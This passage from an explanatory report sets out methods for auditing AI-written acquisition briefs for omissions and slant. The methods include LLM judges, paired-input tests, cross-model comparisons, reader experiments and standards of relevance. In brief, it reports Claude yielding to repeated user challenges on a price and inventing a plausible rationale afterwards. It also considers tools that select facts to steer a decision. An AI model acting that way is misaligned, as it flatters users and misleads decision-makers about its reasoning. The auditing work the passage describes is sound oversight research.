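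The holistic verdicts and scores flagged notes with omissions only slightly more often than complete notes. Listing and checking worked better because it replaced "is anything missing?" with specific questions, such as whether the note mentions the patient's allergy. It still missed most omissions. Omissions were especially hard to detect when the original note stated the fact twice, because the other mention remained after the researchers removed the main one.

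Suppose that 30 of every 100 briefs omit something important and that the single-prompt method performs equally well on them. It would flag about 11 of those 30 and four of the other 70. A flagged brief would have about a 72% chance of an important omission, so flags are worth investigating. But an unflagged brief would still have a 22% chance, not much better than the 30% for an unchecked brief, so the lack of a flag provides little reassurance.

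These error rates may not carry over to executive briefs. Fox and colleagues found that the alarm thresholds they had set on their test notes didn't work on real notes from commercial products, so a company would have to calibrate the method on its own files. The researchers also come from a firm that runs AI judges. Human reviewers miss omissions too. In another study that the researchers cite, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions in AI-drafted messages, about the same rate at which they caught other errors.

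Software for detecting cherry-picking has similar limits. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (Jaradat, Zhang and Li, 2024) compares articles from outlets with different political leanings. The method pools the outlets' statements about an event, predicts which are important, and checks which of those each article omits. The best model identified important statements with 90% accuracy, but labeling every statement "very important" would have been about 65% accurate, because about that share of the statements in the data were.

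The 90% figure measures only how well the method predicts importance, not how well it detects cherry-picked articles. The method also can't find a fact that every outlet left out. Still, staff could apply the same idea to the acquisition by pooling the points in briefs from the head of acquisitions, the finance director and the AI tool, then checking which of these points each brief leaves out.

Cherry-picking is hard to detect when a fact-checker looks at one claim at a time. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes a fact-checking system that sorted claims into categories, including one for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Every prototype had an F1 score close to zero on that category. The paper attributes this partly to a shortage of examples, since fewer than 7% of the training claims belonged to the category.

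### Changing only what should not matter

A paired-input audit needs no list of relevant points. The staff choose a detail that shouldn't affect the analysis, make two versions of the request that differ only in that detail, and run each version many times. They might swap the order of the options, rename "Project Growth" as "Project B", add a sentence saying that the chief executive favours the deal, or replace the supplier's name with an invented one. The measure is the difference in how often the tool recommends buying:

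$$\text{shift}=P(\text{buy}\mid\text{version 1})-P(\text{buy}\mid\text{version 2})$$

Suppose the tool recommends buying in 34 of 50 runs when that option comes first and in 22 of 50 when it comes last. The shift is 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19. With only ten runs of each order, the margin would be about 42 points, and the same shift could easily be due to chance.

The staff should look at the full range of answers as well as the average. In Cohen and Hage-Youssef's pricing audit, repeated challenges split Claude's answers into two groups, one exactly at the suggested price and the other near its original price. The average would have been a price Claude almost never recommended.

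Testing many details is likely to produce false alarms. If an auditor tries 20 irrelevant changes at the usual 5% threshold, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one apparent effect even when the tool ignores every change. Repeating any positive test on new files would remove most of these errors.

People can also disagree about which details are irrelevant. A supplier's name may be informative if the supplier has a record of late deliveries, and a chief executive's opinion may reflect things that aren't in the file. The staff can solve the first problem by inventing supplier names. For the second, they can assign the chief executive's stated opinion at random and say in the prompt that it contains no new information.

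A more serious weakness is that a tool can pass every paired test and still be biased. If it always recommends buying, changing the order, the names or the user's opinion will produce no shift. The staff therefore also need a pair of files that should produce different answers. They could create the second file by reversing the findings in the first, making favourable ones unfavourable and unfavourable ones favourable. If the tool recommends buying both companies, it is barely using the evidence.

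The test files should include decisions as large as the real one, in case the tool gives bad advice only on those.

### Comparing runs, models and people

In a cross-comparison, staff give the same file and request to several models and to analysts who haven't seen any AI output. They run each model several times, then count how many briefs mention each finding. The numbers in this table are invented.

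| Finding | Model A, 20 briefs | Model B, 20 briefs | Analysts, 3 briefs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer survey | 20 | 19 | 3 | All consider it important |
| Rising repair costs | 9 | 11 | 2 | A borderline point, so chance decides |
| A rival's price cut | 2 | 18 | 3 | Model A tends to leave it out |
| The lawsuit | 1 | 2 | 3 | The models share a blind spot |

Without the analysts, the staff would probably conclude that the lawsuit was unimportant, because both models omitted it. But models that share a bias can make the same mistake. If each model omits the lawsuit 40% of the time and their omissions are unrelated, both will omit it 16% of the time. If both omissions have the same cause, such as a mention buried on page 412 of the file, both will omit it 40% of the time.

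Using another company's model as a checker may not help catch omissions. Fox and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a judge from Google's Gemini family. Given a flawed note and its correct version, the judge scored the flawed one lower about 95% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration. For omissions, it did so 55% and 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

Human briefs are useful for comparison but unreliable as a standard of correctness. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinicians' notes against transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was about 11 per note in one collection and seven in the other. Their standard was strict, since a good note can leave out some of what a patient says.

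Results can also depend on who writes the summaries used for comparison. *References Matter* (2025) examined automatic scores that compare a summary with human-written ones. For individual summaries, these scores correlated weakly or not at all with people's judgements of quality. Adding more human summaries improved the correlation in one collection but not in the other. Using three analysts is therefore better than using one, but they can agree and still have chosen the wrong points.

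### Comparing decisions

The most direct test for steering is to give readers the same options, randomly assign them either the AI-generated brief or the full sources, and compare their choices. This estimates the brief's effect on decisions, which can't be inferred from omissions alone because a brief can leave out a great deal without changing what anyone does.

This takes many readers. Let $p_1$ be the share who would buy after reading the full sources, $p_2$ the share who would buy after reading the brief, and $\bar p$ the average of the two. The number of readers needed in each group is

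$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. For a shift from 50% to 60%, the formula gives about 390 readers in each group, or 780 in total.

| True shift in the share who buy | Readers needed in each group |
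|---|---|
| From 50% to 55% | About 1,570 |
| From 50% to 60% | About 390 |
| From 50% to 70% | About 93 |
| From 50% to 90% | About 20 |

A company with 40 suitable executives to test could reliably detect only a very large effect. The test would usually miss a ten-point shift, even though a shift that size would matter a great deal across many acquisitions. Testing real executives will therefore rarely be enough on its own.

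Alternatively, each executive could decide on several past cases, reading the brief for some and the full file for others. Eighty executives with ten cases each would provide 400 decisions based on briefs and 400 based on full files, if each agreed to read five full files. The exact statistical power would depend on how similar each person's decisions were. Asking for a probability that the company is good, as well as a yes or no, would reveal smaller shifts. A company could run the main test on managers and then check whether a few executives respond in the same direction.

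The comparison with full sources also combines several effects. People who read nine hundred pages may tire and skim the last three hundred, so a difference between the groups needn't come from biased selection. A third group could read a brief by independent analysts that is as long as the AI tool's. Comparing the two groups that read briefs would show the effect of the AI tool's choices and wording without the effect of length.

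If all 390 readers in the brief group receive the same brief, the result applies only to that brief. A test of the tool itself requires many files, each with its own brief, preferably from old cases that the readers won't recognise.

### No brief is neutral

The hardest objection to these tests is that there is no neutral brief to measure slant against, because every brief has to leave things out. Even the full file isn't neutral, because somebody decided what to collect. The objection is correct, so every test depends on a standard of relevance.

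| Standard | What the brief should contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Points for and against in the same ratio as the sources | It copies any slant in the file |
| Equal space | As much material for each option as for the others | It makes a weak case look strong |
| Decision value | The points most likely to change the best choice | It depends on what the executive already believes |
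| Set questions | Answers to questions the executive wrote in advance | It misses whatever she didn't think to ask |
| Expert judgement | What experienced analysts would include | Analysts can share a blind spot |

These standards can give different results for the same brief. Suppose a file has eight findings in favour of a purchase and two against, and the brief includes three of the favourable findings and one of the unfavourable ones. The brief is about right by proportionality, since 75% of its findings are favourable compared with 80% of the file's. It leans towards buying by equal space. It leans slightly against buying by coverage, because it includes half of the unfavourable findings but only 38% of the favourable ones. The result by decision value depends on whether the missing unfavourable finding is serious enough to stop the deal.

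Research on fair summaries, including the tests by Huang and colleagues, often counts a summary as fair if it represents views in the same proportions as its source material. This standard is reasonable for voters' tweets, where each opinion might deserve equal weight, but it is a bad one for the acquisition, because the target company could make the brief more favourable by sending more good news.

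Decision value fits an executive's needs best, and although nobody can calculate it exactly for every sentence in a file, a written rule can approximate it. The staff might require the brief to include anything that could stop the deal or change the price by more than 5%, and to answer the chief executive's questions. The rule must also exclude minor points. One method that Fox and colleagues tried checked notes against about 62 facts per consultation, many of which no normal note would contain, and it flagged 98.7% of complete notes.

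People and models apply a standard more consistently when it is written down. When two models graded the importance of medical details without written criteria, their agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.18. With written criteria, two models reached 0.66, although the models and some of the details were different. A clinician outside the study later applied the same criteria to 12 findings, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three. This shows that the criteria are usable, but people can apply criteria consistently even when the criteria are wrong.

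An analyst can establish that a brief leans towards buying when judged by a stated rule, but not that it departs from neutrality. If the lean remains under several reasonable rules, the choice of rule matters less.

### Telling a consistent lean from one poor summary

A single one-sided brief may be due to chance. If a tool picked three findings at random from the acquisition file, one brief in twelve would contain only good news. That brief would have a lean of 60 points, the same as one written by someone determined to sell the deal.

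Chance should average out over many briefs, while a consistent lean remains. When a tool picks three findings at random from ten that are evenly split, the lean has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 31 points. The average lean of 20 such briefs has a standard error of

$$\frac{31}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 7\text{ points}$$

A single brief with two favourable findings and one unfavourable one has a lean of 20 points, which is unremarkable. But an average lean of 20 points across 20 briefs is almost three standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

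The staff need to decide in advance which leans to look for. Suppose a tool always favours whatever its user wants, and half of its users want to buy and half do not. Its average lean towards buying would be close to zero, but its average lean towards the user's view would be large. The staff could measure each brief's lean towards buying, towards the user's view, towards the vendor's interests and towards the first document in the file.

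Poor summaries can do harm even without a consistent lean. A tool that errs by 30 points in a random direction will mislead the chief executive about many individual companies. The two problems need different remedies, because combining several runs reduces random errors but not a consistent lean.

### What evidence of intention would require

All four tests measure effects on the brief or the decision, so even a large, consistent lean doesn't show that anyone intended it. Jaradat and colleagues define cherry-picking as deliberate, but their method detects only missing statements, so it can't distinguish an editor who suppressed a fact from one who never heard of it.

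Tests can narrow down why briefs favor one option. Suppose the AI tool recommends buying in 30% of runs on similar files, but the last five briefs that reached the chief executive all recommended it. If her staff had forwarded the first brief the tool produced each time, all five would recommend buying only about once in 400 times. More likely, somebody ran the tool repeatedly and chose which version to send. Even then, that person may have picked the clearest brief without caring what it recommended.

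Proving intent would require evidence of what people knew and wanted. Strong evidence would include an instruction telling the tool to play down lawsuits, a payment from the target company to the vendor, or a message asking for "a version the board will like". Discarded drafts would show what somebody chose not to forward. The vendor's internal test results might also show that it knew about a slant and kept it because it increased sales.

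It is harder to establish whether a model itself can intend to mislead. A model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence, because the model can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, as Claude did when it changed its T-shirt price. Stronger evidence would be a pattern that depended on the goal, such as a tool that mentioned lawsuits only when they supported the option it was told to promote. That would show that the selection served the goal, though the goal could still belong to whoever wrote the instructions.

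Much of the evidence of steering disappears unless somebody saves it. A company that may later need to know why a brief favored one option should start keeping the instructions, model version, source file and every draft on the day it adopts the AI tool.
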